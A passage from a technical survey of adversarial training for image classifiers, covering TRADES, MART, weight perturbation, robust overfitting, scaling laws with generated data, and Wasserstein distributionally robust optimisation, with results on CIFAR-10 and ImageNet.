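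Latorre and colleagues proposed Danskin's Descent Direction as a remedy. It uses several perturbations of each example to look for a direction that lowers the maximum loss. On CIFAR-10, it increased robustness faster than PGD early in training, in networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation (layers that rescale activations using minibatch averages). PGD training still worked better on the more usual networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why. So far, the error in the proof does not seem to have done much harm in practice.

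### TRADES and the two kinds of error

Plain PGD training has no setting for how much clean accuracy to give up, apart from the radius. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced one with a method called TRADES. They start from three probabilities:

- The natural error is the probability that the classifier gets an unaltered input wrong.
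- The boundary error is the probability that it gets the unaltered input right, but the decision boundary is within ε of that input.
- The robust error is the probability that it gets at least one input in the perturbation set wrong.

If an opponent can produce a wrong answer, either the answer was wrong already or a permitted change can carry the input across the boundary. These cases cannot overlap, so

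robust error = natural error + boundary error

Zhang and colleagues show how much natural and robust error can differ, using inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The correct label alternates between negative and positive on intervals of length ε. With ε = 0.1, inputs from 0 to 0.1 are negative, inputs from 0.1 to 0.2 are positive, and so on. The Bayes classifier, which gives the most probable label for each input, has a natural error of 0%. Its robust error is 100%, because every input is within 0.1 of a boundary and the opponent can always change the answer, for instance by moving 0.14 to 0.09. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but moving the input never changes its answer, so its natural and robust errors are both 50%.

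The example is somewhat artificial, since moving 0.14 to 0.09 also changes the correct label, but it shows that minimising one error can be a very bad way to minimise the other.

Gradient methods cannot minimise these errors directly, because an error count is flat almost everywhere and jumps when an answer changes. Zhang and colleagues replace each error with a smooth surrogate. For two classes, let f(x) be the score, with its sign as the answer, and let s(z) be a decreasing function that is at least 1 whenever z is zero or negative, such as log₂(1 + exp(−z)). The ordinary surrogate loss s(y·f(x)) takes the place of the natural error. For the boundary error, the derivation goes as follows:

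1. Drop the condition that the unaltered answer is right. This can only increase the probability.
2. The boundary is within ε of x exactly when some permitted change gives f(x + δ) a different sign from f(x), which makes their product negative.
3. The surrogate is at least 1 whenever that product is negative, so the average of max s(f(x)·f(x + δ)/λ) is an upper bound on the boundary error, for any positive λ.

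Zhang and colleagues prove that no better bound of this form holds for all data distributions and classifiers. They also tested the bound on a network trained to tell handwritten 1s from 3s, and describe the gap between the bound and the measured robust error as very small. The gap was below 0.007, but the robust error was only about 0.006, so the bound was roughly twice the measured error.

For more than two classes they use a heuristic version of the loss, which the proof does not cover:

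L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ in S of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ))

p(x) is the list of class probabilities for x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two lists are identical and grows as they diverge. The weight β equals 1/λ. The first term fits the correct label on the clean input, and the second penalises disagreement between the clean and attacked predictions. Plain PGD training instead fits the label on the attacked input. The TRADES attack maximises the disagreement rather than the loss on the label. It has to start from a slightly perturbed input because the disagreement and its gradient are both zero at the original one.

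Suppose a network gives the correct one of two classes 90% on the clean input and 60% on the attacked one. The clean loss is 0.11 and the disagreement is 0.23, so the total is 0.33 with β = 1 and 1.46 with β = 6. A network that always gives both classes 50% has a loss of 0.69 whatever β is, so the first network has the lower loss at β = 1 but not at β = 6. Likewise, in the interval example, a very small weight leads to the Bayes classifier and a very large one to the constant classifier.

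Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of the weight on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, using a 20-step PGD attack:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Increasing β from 0.1 to 1 raised robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4. Increasing it from 1 to 5 raised robust accuracy by only 6 more points and lowered clean accuracy by another 5. On MNIST, the largest β lowered clean accuracy by just a quarter of a point. Varying β cannot show whether the loss of clean accuracy on harder data is unavoidable.

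### How much TRADES gained

In the first published comparison, a wide CIFAR-10 network trained using TRADES with β = 6 had 56.6% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. Its clean accuracy was lower, at 84.9% compared with 87.3%. On MNIST, accuracy under attack was almost the same (96.07% against 96.01%). TRADES also won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, in which other contestants supplied the attacks. Fooling the winning entry required perturbations 11% larger on average than fooling the runner-up.

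Later comparisons show a much smaller lead for TRADES over plain PGD training on CIFAR-10. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reports ResNet-18 accuracies under AutoAttack of 47.1% for plain PGD training and 48.6% for TRADES. The lead was also only one point under 20-step PGD, so the stronger attack does not explain the change. A better baseline probably explains more of it. According to *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, stopping PGD training early can match the gains of almost all earlier improvements, including TRADES.

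Results for wider networks depend just as much on the baseline. Jin and colleagues list 53.0% accuracy under AutoAttack for TRADES. For PGD training, they list 46.3% in one experiment and 53.4% for an earlier network of the same depth and twice the width. TRADES is still useful because β directly controls the balance between the two errors, but the original lead of almost ten points overstates its advantage over well-tuned PGD training.

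### MART and misclassified examples

TRADES applies the same penalty to every example. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) asked whether this makes sense for examples that the network gets wrong even without an attack, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*. They trained a small CIFAR-10 network against PGD and picked out two equally large sets of training images: the 13% that it misclassified and a set that it classified correctly. Then they retrained the network several times, treating one of the two sets differently each time.

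Test robustness fell drastically when the misclassified images were left unattacked during retraining, but barely changed when the correctly classified ones were left unattacked. The strength of the attack on the misclassified images made little difference, since FGSM worked about as well as PGD. Adding a TRADES-style disagreement penalty for those images helped most, while the same penalty on correctly classified images helped less.

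Their method, MART (misclassification-aware adversarial training), uses this loss:

BCE(p(x + δ), y) + β · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)) · (1 − p_y(x))

The factor 1 − p_y(x) weights the disagreement penalty, where p_y(x) is the probability of the correct class on the clean input. If that probability is 95%, the weight is 0.05, and if it is 20%, the weight is 0.8. A continuous weight avoids sharply dividing examples into right and wrong, and it changes as the network improves. BCE (boosted cross-entropy) is the usual loss on the attacked input plus a term that penalises a high probability on the likeliest wrong class.

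For a misclassified image, the disagreement penalty pulls the attacked prediction towards a clean prediction that is itself wrong. Wang and colleagues accept this because fitting the correct label under attack may be too hard when the network cannot yet fit it on the clean image. The BCE term still pulls the attacked prediction towards the correct label.

### Separate losses for the opponent and the model

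An attack that maximises cross-entropy can choose a perturbation that the network still classifies correctly over one that it misclassifies. Suppose one perturbation gives the correct class 34% and two other classes 33% each, while another gives the correct class 45% and one wrong class 55%. The attack chooses the first because its cross-entropy is higher, 1.08 against 0.80, even though only the second causes an error. Cevher and colleagues therefore give the attack a different objective. For each wrong class, their method looks for the perturbation that raises that class's score furthest above the correct one, and then keeps the perturbation with the largest gap. The model still minimises cross-entropy on the resulting example.

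The best targeted attack (BETA) method showed no robust overfitting in its learning curves, but it needs a separate attack for every wrong class, or nine per image on CIFAR-10.

### Perturbing the weights as well

Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, changed the weights at which the program computes the gradient. They began with a ResNet-18 that reached 84% robust accuracy on its CIFAR-10 training images but only 43% on test images. They measured how sharply the robust loss rose when they moved the weights a short way in a random direction, generating new attacks for each set of weights. Earlier researchers had reused attacks made for the original weights, which underestimates the loss. The loss surface was flat while training and test robustness were close, and became steeper as the gap between them grew.

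Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) adds a second opponent, who may change the weights by a small amount v:

min over θ of max over v of [ robust loss at θ + v ]

The size of v in each layer is at most a fixed fraction γ of the size of that layer's weights. An absolute limit would make little sense, because multiplying one ReLU layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. Each update has four steps:

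1. Attack the inputs with PGD.
2. Take one gradient step on the weights that raises the average loss on the attacked minibatch, within the limit. This gives v.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at θ + v.
4. Remove v and apply that gradient to the original weights θ.

The input attack perturbs each example separately, while a single v has to raise the loss on the whole minibatch. One step is enough to compute v, so an update with a ten-step PGD attack takes about twelve forward and backward passes instead of eleven.

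Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, found the same correlation between flatness and test robustness using flatness measures that do not change when the layers are rescaled. But flatness alone does not ensure high robustness. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, early stopping gave the flattest surface but not the highest test robustness, because the network had not yet fitted the training data well enough. The best evidence for AWP is that adding it improves robustness. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, adding it to TRADES raised AutoAttack accuracy from 48.6% to 51.7% on ResNet-18 and from 52.7% to 56.2% on a wider network.

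### Averaged weights, softer labels and other settings

Current recipes often test a running average of the weights instead of the final weights. After each update, the program computes

average ← τ · average + (1 − τ) · θ

With τ = 0.999, the weights from 1,000 updates ago still count 37% as much in the average as the newest ones. Averaging smooths out fluctuations between updates and takes almost no computation. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, PGD training did much worse without it.

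Label smoothing lowers the target probability for the correct class from 100% to, for example, 90%, and shares the other 10% among the remaining classes. The loss is then lowest at 90% confidence, so training no longer pushes the network's confidence towards 100%. Jin and colleagues describe variants that soften only the labels of attacked inputs.

Differences in less visible settings make comparisons difficult. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* found that the TRADES code used a weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) of 0.0002, while a later PGD study used 0.0005. The two also drew their random starts from different distributions. During the attack, one used stored averages for batch normalisation, while the other used averages from the current minibatch.

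The usual optimiser, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, may also be poorly suited to adversarial training. Dabouei, Taherkhani and colleagues found in *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* that adversarial training produces larger and more variable gradients than ordinary training. This slows the optimiser, so their method regulates how much each example contributes to the average gradient.

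### S2O: a penalty on correlated weights

Jin and colleagues' own method, S2O (second-order statistics optimisation), adds a term to the gradient itself. They treat the weights as random variables and derive an upper bound on robust error for new data, which depends partly on how strongly the weights are correlated. Computing those correlations exactly would take too much memory, so S2O estimates them from the activations that enter the last layer. The update becomes

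∇(adversarial loss) + α · ∇(‖A_clean‖² + ‖A_attacked‖²)

Each A is a normalised inverse of the covariance matrix of those activations, on clean or attacked inputs, and ‖A‖² is the sum of its squared entries. The penalty is smallest when the activations are uncorrelated. It is several approximations away from the proven bound, so the case for S2O depends mainly on experiments. These are the ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10:

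| Training method | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 82.4% | 52.8% | 47.1% |
| Plain PGD + S2O | 83.7% | 55.1% | 48.3% |
| TRADES | 82.9% | 53.8% | 48.6% |
| TRADES + AWP | 82.3% | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| TRADES + AWP + S2O | 83.8% | 57.3% | 52.4% |

S2O improved both clean and robust accuracy, and increased training time by about 20%. When Jin and colleagues added S2O to plain training, the gain under AutoAttack was only about half the gain under PGD, and the AutoAttack gain depended on α. The table's results for plain training with S2O use α = 0.1. At α = 0.3, accuracy was still 1.5 points higher than with plain training alone under PGD, but 0.6 points lower under AutoAttack. On the wider network, adding S2O to TRADES and AWP raised clean accuracy by one point but lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 56.2% to 55.9%.

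## Overfitting, training data and model size

Adversarial training lowers the robust loss on the training examples, but a network that withstands attacks on those examples may still fail on new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a wide CIFAR-10 network against PGD until it classified nearly all its training images correctly under attack. Its test accuracy was 87% on clean images but only 47% under attack, so the failure was mainly in robustness. On MNIST, the same kind of training gave about 90% accuracy under attack, with a fairly small gap between training and test images.

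A large network can fit its decision boundary around the perturbation set of each of 50,000 training images, but the boundary can still pass close to new images.

### Robust overfitting

Ordinary deep networks usually keep improving on test data long after they fit the training set. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarially trained networks do not. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues, reducing the learning rate after 100 and 150 epochs. Shortly after the first reduction, the robust test error (the share of attacked test images that the network gets wrong) fell to 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, while the robust training loss kept falling. They called this robust overfitting, which is distinct from catastrophic overfitting.

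The same thing happened on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The simplest remedy for overfitting is to stop training early and keep the weights from the best epoch. Early stopping also accounts for most of the lead that TRADES first showed over plain PGD training. When Rice and colleagues ran the TRADES code to the end, its robust error fell to 44.1% before rising to 50.6%, so the published 43.4% depended on stopping early. With the same network design and the same 20-step attack, plain PGD training with early stopping had an error of 42.3%.

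Choosing the best epoch by its test error lets the test set influence the choice of weights, which is a mild form of cheating. Rice and colleagues therefore held out 1,000 training images to decide when to stop. On a smaller network, this gave a test error of 46.9%, almost the same as the 46.7% from choosing on the test set.

They also tried penalties on the weights and two kinds of data augmentation: cutout, which blanks out part of each image, and mixup, which blends pairs of images. Without early stopping, the best settings of these methods ended with errors between 48.8% and 55.2%, worse than early stopping alone. Wider networks had lower errors at their best epoch, but they too lost robustness when training continued. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that sufficiently large networks can fit attacked training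 data almost perfectly and still be robust on new data, if the classes are well separated and the data are good enough. But the proof constructs such networks by hand and does not show that gradient descent would find them.

### Why robustness can require more examples

Schmidt and colleagues suspected that CIFAR-10 might simply be too small, and studied a model of the data in which they could work out how many examples robustness requires. Each input has d coordinates. A fair coin decides the label y, which is +1 or −1, and the input is

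x = y · θ* + noise

Here θ* is the unknown centre of the positive class. Its length is √d, so a typical coordinate has magnitude about 1. The noise is Gaussian and independent in each coordinate, with standard deviation σ up to a constant times d^(1/4). In high dimensions, the noise in a single coordinate can therefore be much larger than the signal, but the class can still be determined from all the coordinates together.

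A single training example is enough for ordinary accuracy, because a linear classifier with weights w = yx has an error of at most 1% on new inputs with high probability. But w also contains all the noise in that example, and an ℓ∞ opponent can lower the margin by ε‖w‖₁, as in the linear case above.

Suppose d is 10,000, every coordinate of θ* is +1 or −1, and σ is 5. With one training example, the margin on new inputs averages about 10,000 and typically varies by about 2,550, so errors are very rare. But the weights have a mean absolute size of about 4.1, so an opponent with ε = 0.5 can lower every margin by about 20,300, which makes the classifier get almost every new input wrong.

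Averaging yx over 25 examples leaves the average margin at about 10,000 but reduces the noise in each weight from 5 to 1. The opponent can now lower the margin by only about 5,800, so almost every answer stays correct. In general, for small fixed ε, the number of examples this averaging method needs grows in proportion to ε²√d.

No other learning method can do much better. Schmidt and colleagues proved that with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, up to a constant, the expected robust error of any algorithm is close to 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer. The proof works roughly as follows:

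1. Draw θ* at random, with each coordinate from a standard Gaussian distribution, and give the algorithm n examples.
2. The examples lead to a best estimate z of the centre. Given only these examples, new positive inputs follow a Gaussian distribution around z, and new negative inputs follow one of the same shape around −z.
3. A typical coordinate of z has size √(n/(σ² + n)). With σ² proportional to √d, all the coordinates stay below ε until n is roughly ε²√d. The logarithm allows for the largest coordinate.
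4. The opponent can therefore subtract z from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart.

Unlimited computation would not help. The adversary does not need to know the classifier, because a single perturbation for each class works against every classifier.

The result depends heavily on the type of data. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1. If ε is below 1, rounding each coordinate to the nearer value removes the perturbation, and one example is again enough. MNIST pixels are mostly close to black or white, and adding a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of MNIST images that robust training needed. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, ordinary accuracy levelled off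 with far fewer images than robust accuracy did, as the Gaussian model would suggest.

However, more data does not always reduce the loss of clean accuracy. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020) proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* that, for similar models, extra examples can widen the difference in clean error between robust and ordinary classifiers before eventually narrowing it.

### Unlabelled images

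Labelling images is expensive, but robust training can make good use of unlabelled images. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into an accuracy part and a stability part. Stability means that the prediction stays the same when the opponent changes the input, which can be checked without a label. The disagreement penalty in TRADES also measures stability without labels.

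*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that adding unlabelled images to a training set of 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images raised robust accuracy by 21.7 points, more than 95% of the gain from adding the same number of labelled images.

Carmon and colleagues took a similar approach in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They used an ordinary classifier to guess labels for the unlabelled images, then ran adversarial training on these and the labelled images together. Rice and colleagues tested this with 500,000 extra images and reached a robust error of 40.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.7% without them. It was the only remedy they tried that clearly improved on early stopping. They still had to stop early, because the error fluctuated a lot late in training and averaged 47.1% over the last few epochs. *Improving Adversarial Robustness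 via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) describes settings in which extra images from a different source helped even more than images from the original source.

### Generated images

Diffusion models made it possible to generate extra training images instead of collecting them. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and can then produce new ones by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. In 2021 Gowal and colleagues used 100 million images from such a model to reach 66.1% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, kept almost the same training method as earlier work but used a newer diffusion model. With 50 million generated images, a large network reached 93.25% clean accuracy and 70.69% robust accuracy, compared with 66.58% robust accuracy for the best previous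 network trained with additional real images.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of generated images while training a smaller network for 400 epochs:

| Generated images | AutoAttack accuracy at the best epoch | AutoAttack accuracy at the last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4% | 45.3% |
| 100,000 | 58.9% | 53.4% |
| 200,000 | 59.9% | 59.1% |
| 500,000 | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| 1 million | 63.4% | 63.5% |
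| 50 million | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Robust overfitting practically disappeared at about 500,000 images, and early stopping no longer mattered much. Adding more images helped little at this network size and training length, but helped more with longer training. With 20 million generated images, training for 2,400 epochs instead of 400 raised accuracy from 63.8% to 67.3%.

Higher-quality generated images also improve robust accuracy, but with diminishing returns. The usual measure of quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is lower when the generated images are statistically closer to real ones. A million images made in five denoising steps had an FID of 35.5 and gave 57.8% robust accuracy. Ten steps lowered the FID to 2.5 and raised accuracy to 62.8%, and 20 steps gave an FID of 1.8 and 63.4% accuracy.

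It is somewhat surprising that training on generated images works, because the CIFAR-10 diffusion model learned from the same 50,000 images as the classifier and its output therefore contains no new observations. One plausible explanation is that a diffusion model generalises well from those images and its output fills in some of the space between them. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, doubt that image quality is the main reason, and point to an earlier finding that generated images are easier to classify than real ones.

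### A scaling law for robustness

If more data, better data and larger networks all help, how far could they go together? Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, carried out 238 training runs on CIFAR-10 to find out. The runs for the scaling law covered eight networks with 6 million to 316 million weights, 5 million to 100 million generated images, and seven levels of image quality. The networks saw nearly every image only once, so the effect of each additional image would be visible. Bartoldson and colleagues then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images:

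L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + B / D^0.23 + E

B = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^−0.28

E = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. Doubling either one reduces its term by about 15%. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images of the given quality. Worse images raise E. They also lower B, leaving less loss for additional images to remove. The formula predicted the results well on two sets of generated images that Bartoldson and colleagues had left out of the fit.

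The formula also predicts how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and training data. With high-quality images, the two should grow at about the same rate. By this standard, the record network of Wang and colleagues was too large for its training data. With the same computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of the size on more images and reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, about one percentage point higher than Wang's network. Their best network had 366 million weights and trained on real CIFAR-10 images mixed with 300 million different generated images, many of them used more than once. It reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. A network trained only on generated images reached 71.7% robust accuracy.

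Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to predict accuracy from loss. With perfect images (an FID of 0) and unlimited model size and data, the remaining loss of 0.48 corresponds to about 90% robust accuracy. With images from the best generator they had (an FID of 1.65), the ceiling falls to about 84%.

Progress towards the ceiling would also be slow because, according to the formula, halving the remaining distance takes several hundred times as much computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs. Their best network used a little over 10^21 operations.

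### Images that no longer fit their labels

Bartoldson and colleagues also checked whether people could classify the images that fooled their best network. The network had misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, either in their original form or after AutoAttack altered them. GPT-4 and three members of the research group classified the attacked versions, and the three people then classified the originals. On average, the people's accuracy was 25 percentage points lower on the attacked versions.

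They counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people gave the correct label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the whole test set. For 39% of these, most of the four made the same wrong choice as the network, for example because an attacked horse now looked like a dog. The others were mostly too unclear to recognise.

If people classified the remaining 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%. The often-quoted figure of about 10% is this estimated human error rate, which is somewhat higher than the share of invalid images. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. A radius of 8/255 therefore does not always preserve the label, and a network could get a perfect score on this benchmark only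 by giving some answers that people would consider wrong.

The striking agreement between the human estimate and the predicted ceiling is weaker evidence than it looks. The attack targeted one network, and attacks on other networks would produce different images. Attacks on robust networks tend to fool people more often, so the human estimate could change as networks improve. The estimate also comes from only three participants, all from the same laboratory.

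The extrapolation is also weak because no generator in the study came close to an FID of 0, and FID may not capture what makes an image useful for robust training. A second formula, which fitted a wider range of image qualities, leaves a loss of 0.52 even with perfect images. By the same conversion, this puts the ceiling at about 87%, so no amount of computation would reach 90%. Since the curve is almost flat near the ceiling, small changes to the formula can alter the estimate of 10^30 operations by many orders of magnitude. The slow growth at today's scale is much better supported than the exact ceiling or the computation needed to approach it.

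Bartoldson and colleagues also used only one dataset, one radius and one family of networks, and a better design or training method could change the constants in their formula. Huang and colleagues list a vision transformer that reached 71.31% with 50 million generated images, compared with 70.69% for the convolutional network of Wang and colleagues. They raised this to 72.03% by training the classifier's internal features to resemble those of a diffusion model. Both gains are too small to refute the forecast, but the formula does not include changes in architecture or new training signals.

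### The highest results so far

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the leaderboard's top entries as of July 2026. The highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75.28% at a radius of 8/255, with 93.6% clean accuracy. On ImageNet, the highest was 62.12% at a radius of 4/255, with 78.80% clean accuracy.

Both results date from 2024 and come from MeanSparse, a method by Amini and colleagues that modifies a network's features after training. The CIFAR-10 entry uses the same architecture as Bartoldson and colleagues' best network but is about 1.6 points more robust. RobustBench had no entries newer than 2024, so higher results may exist elsewhere. Huang and colleagues published lower results in February 2026, with 72.03% on CIFAR-10 and 56.42% on ImageNet.

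### Large datasets without adversarial training

Many current vision models learn from billions of images without any adversarial training. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They altered images with random perturbations, geometric masks, inserted objects, image corruptions and changes of artistic style, then measured how often an alteration made a model misclassify an image it had classified correctly.

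Increasing the training data tenfold lowered this rate by 3.2 points on average, while increasing model size tenfold lowered it by 13.4 points. Across the full range from 1.2 million to 22 billion images, the rate fell by only about 13 points, from 36% to 23%. Part of that drop probably comes from model size, because the models with more data also tended to be larger. The choice of training images also seems to matter. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, failed on 10.3% of the altered images, and models trained on about 155 times as much data failed slightly more often.

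These alterations did not use the models' gradients and had no size limit, so the results cannot be compared with accuracy under AutoAttack. Huang and colleagues provide some evidence on small, targeted perturbations, though from a diffusion model rather than a model trained on billions of images. A simple classifier built on the diffusion model's features withstood very small perturbations better than an ordinary network, but needed adversarial training to be competitive at larger radii. For ImageNet, they adversarially trained networks that had already learned general visual features from a large image collection. One such network reached 49.4% robust accuracy at a radius of 4/255, and adding 4 million generated images raised this to 54.3%.

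## Distributionally robust optimisation with the Wasserstein distance

In the training methods described so far, the opponent has a separate limit for every example. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead minimises the worst expected loss over an uncertainty set of distributions P around the observed distribution P₀, which gives each of the n training examples a weight of 1/n:

min over θ of [ max over P with W(P₀, P) ≤ ρ of E_P L(θ, z) ]

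Here z is an input together with its label, W is a distance between distributions, and ρ is the radius of the set. If ρ is zero, P must equal P₀ and the formula reduces to ERM.

### Distance as the cost of moving mass

A transport plan specifies how much probability mass goes from each place to each other place. The Wasserstein distance comes from the cheapest plan that turns one distribution into the other:

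W_p(P₀, P) = ( min over plans of the average of distance^p )^(1/p)

Suppose P₀ has half its mass at 0 and half at 1, while P has half at 0.1 and half at 1.3. The optimal plan moves the mass at 0 to 0.1 and the mass at 1 to 1.3. The average distance is 0.2, so W₁ = 0.2. A larger p gives more weight to long moves, so W₂ is about 0.22, and W∞, which counts only the longest move, is 0.3.

In classification, the transport cost of changing a label is usually set to infinity, so the opponent can alter only the inputs. The new inputs do not have to appear in the training set, whereas a limit on the KL divergence would only let the opponent reweight the existing examples.

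### Adversarial training as a special case

In 2017, Staib and Jegelka proved in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* that ordinary adversarial training is DRO with the W∞ distance. If W∞ is at most ε, no mass may move further than ε, which is the usual limit on each example. If W_p is at most ε for a finite p, only the average of distance^p is limited, to ε^p. The opponent can still move every example by up to ε, but can also leave some examples alone and move others further, so the worst expected loss is at least as high as the ordinary robust loss.

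Suppose four examples are 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 away from the decision boundary, and ε is 0.25. With W∞, each example can move at most 0.25, so the opponent can push only the first to the boundary. With W₂, the squared distances can total at most 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, which is enough for the first two (0.01 + 0.09). With W₁, the distances can total at most 4 × 0.25 = 1.0, which is enough for the first three.

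The difference is also large for real networks. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) built an attack that works like this example. It searches for misclassified points near each test image, then uses a linear program to decide how much of each image's mass to move there. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 84.6% clean accuracy had 55.5% accuracy against AutoAttack under the W∞ limit with a radius of 8/255. Against the new attack with the same radius, its accuracy was 25.2% under W₂ and 12.9% under W₁. Some of that drop may not be the network's fault, because the search can move an image by up to 32/255, and Bartoldson and colleagues found that even changes of 8/255 sometimes make an image unrecognisable to people.

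Staib and Jegelka hoped that training against the stronger opponent would also help on new data. If the true distribution is within ε₁ of the training distribution, then training with a radius of ε₁ + ε₂ covers every attack of size ε₂ on the true distribution. However, in high dimensions the distance between the two distributions shrinks very slowly as the training sample grows, so ε₁ may be large.

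Their training method stores a budget for each example and shifts budget towards the examples where it raises the loss most. On MNIST it worked about as well as ordinary FGSM training, but training on multi-step attacks gave the lowest error. Staib and Jegelka suggest that their algorithm may not have found the worst distribution, or that making the model resist the stronger attack may have raised its loss under the ordinary one. As p increased, the stored budgets clustered around the common value of 0.1 and the results approached those of FGSM training, as the theory predicts.

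### A price instead of a limit

With an average budget, the opponent has to compare all the training examples before moving any of them, which is awkward when training uses small minibatches. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, avoided this by replacing the limit ρ with a price γ for each unit of transport cost. The opponent now maximises

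E_P L(θ, z) − γ · W_c(P₀, P)

where W_c is the lowest average cost of moving the mass, and the cost c is usually the squared distance. Because there is no shared budget, examples no longer compete with each other. The opponent can choose the best destination for each one separately, so the maximum is the average over the training examples z₀ of

φ_γ(z₀) = max over z of [ L(θ, z) − γ · c(z, z₀) ]

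A duality theorem links this back to the original problem:

worst expected loss within ρ = min over γ ≥ 0 of [ γρ + average of φ_γ ]

Each radius ρ therefore corresponds to some penalty γ. Sinha and colleagues fix γ rather than choosing ρ in advance. The radius is then the average transport cost of the adversary's changes to the data.

For a one-dimensional example, take the loss 2z, the cost (z − z₀)² and γ = 5. The opponent maximises 2z − 5(z − z₀)², whose derivative, 2 − 10(z − z₀), is zero when z − z₀ = 0.2. Moving the point by 0.2 raises the loss by 0.4, but the penalty is 5 × 0.04 = 0.2, so the penalised loss rises by only 0.2. If every example has this loss, the radius reached is ρ = 0.04, and adding γρ = 0.2 to the rise in the penalised loss gives the 0.4 rise in the original loss.

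### Why a high price makes the problem solvable

The loss in this example is a straight line, so subtracting the squared-distance penalty always leaves a curve with a single peak. A loss that curves upwards can cancel the penalty. If the loss is 2z + 3z² and the starting point is 0, the penalised loss is 2z + (3 − γ)z². At γ = 5, it has one peak, at z = 0.5. At γ = 2, it rises without limit, and the opponent moves the point as far as the input space allows.

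Let L_zz bound how fast the gradient of the loss changes with the input. With a squared-distance cost, the penalised loss is strongly concave whenever γ is greater than L_zz/2, so it has exactly one maximum and gradient ascent converges to it quickly. This removes the two main doubts about using Danskin's theorem, because distant perturbations cannot tie and the attack approaches the true maximum.

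The argument holds only if the loss is smooth. Sinha and colleagues prove that the inner problem is NP-hard for networks with ReLU units, whose kinks make the gradient jump. They therefore use exponential linear units (ELUs), which have no kink at zero. Each training update starts from the original example, perturbs it by gradient ascent on the penalised loss, and then takes an ordinary gradient step on the weights at the perturbed example. Sinha and colleagues prove that this procedure converges at the same rate as ordinary stochastic gradient descent if γ is large enough. Training takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other multi-step methods.

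### The certificate

The duality formula also gives an upper bound on the worst expected loss, because any choice of γ gives a value at least as high as the minimum. Sinha and colleagues extend this from the training data to the unknown distribution that produced it. With probability at least 1 − e^(−t), the following holds for all weights, radii and prices at once:

worst expected loss within ρ of the true distribution ≤ γρ + average of φ_γ on the training data + εₙ(t)

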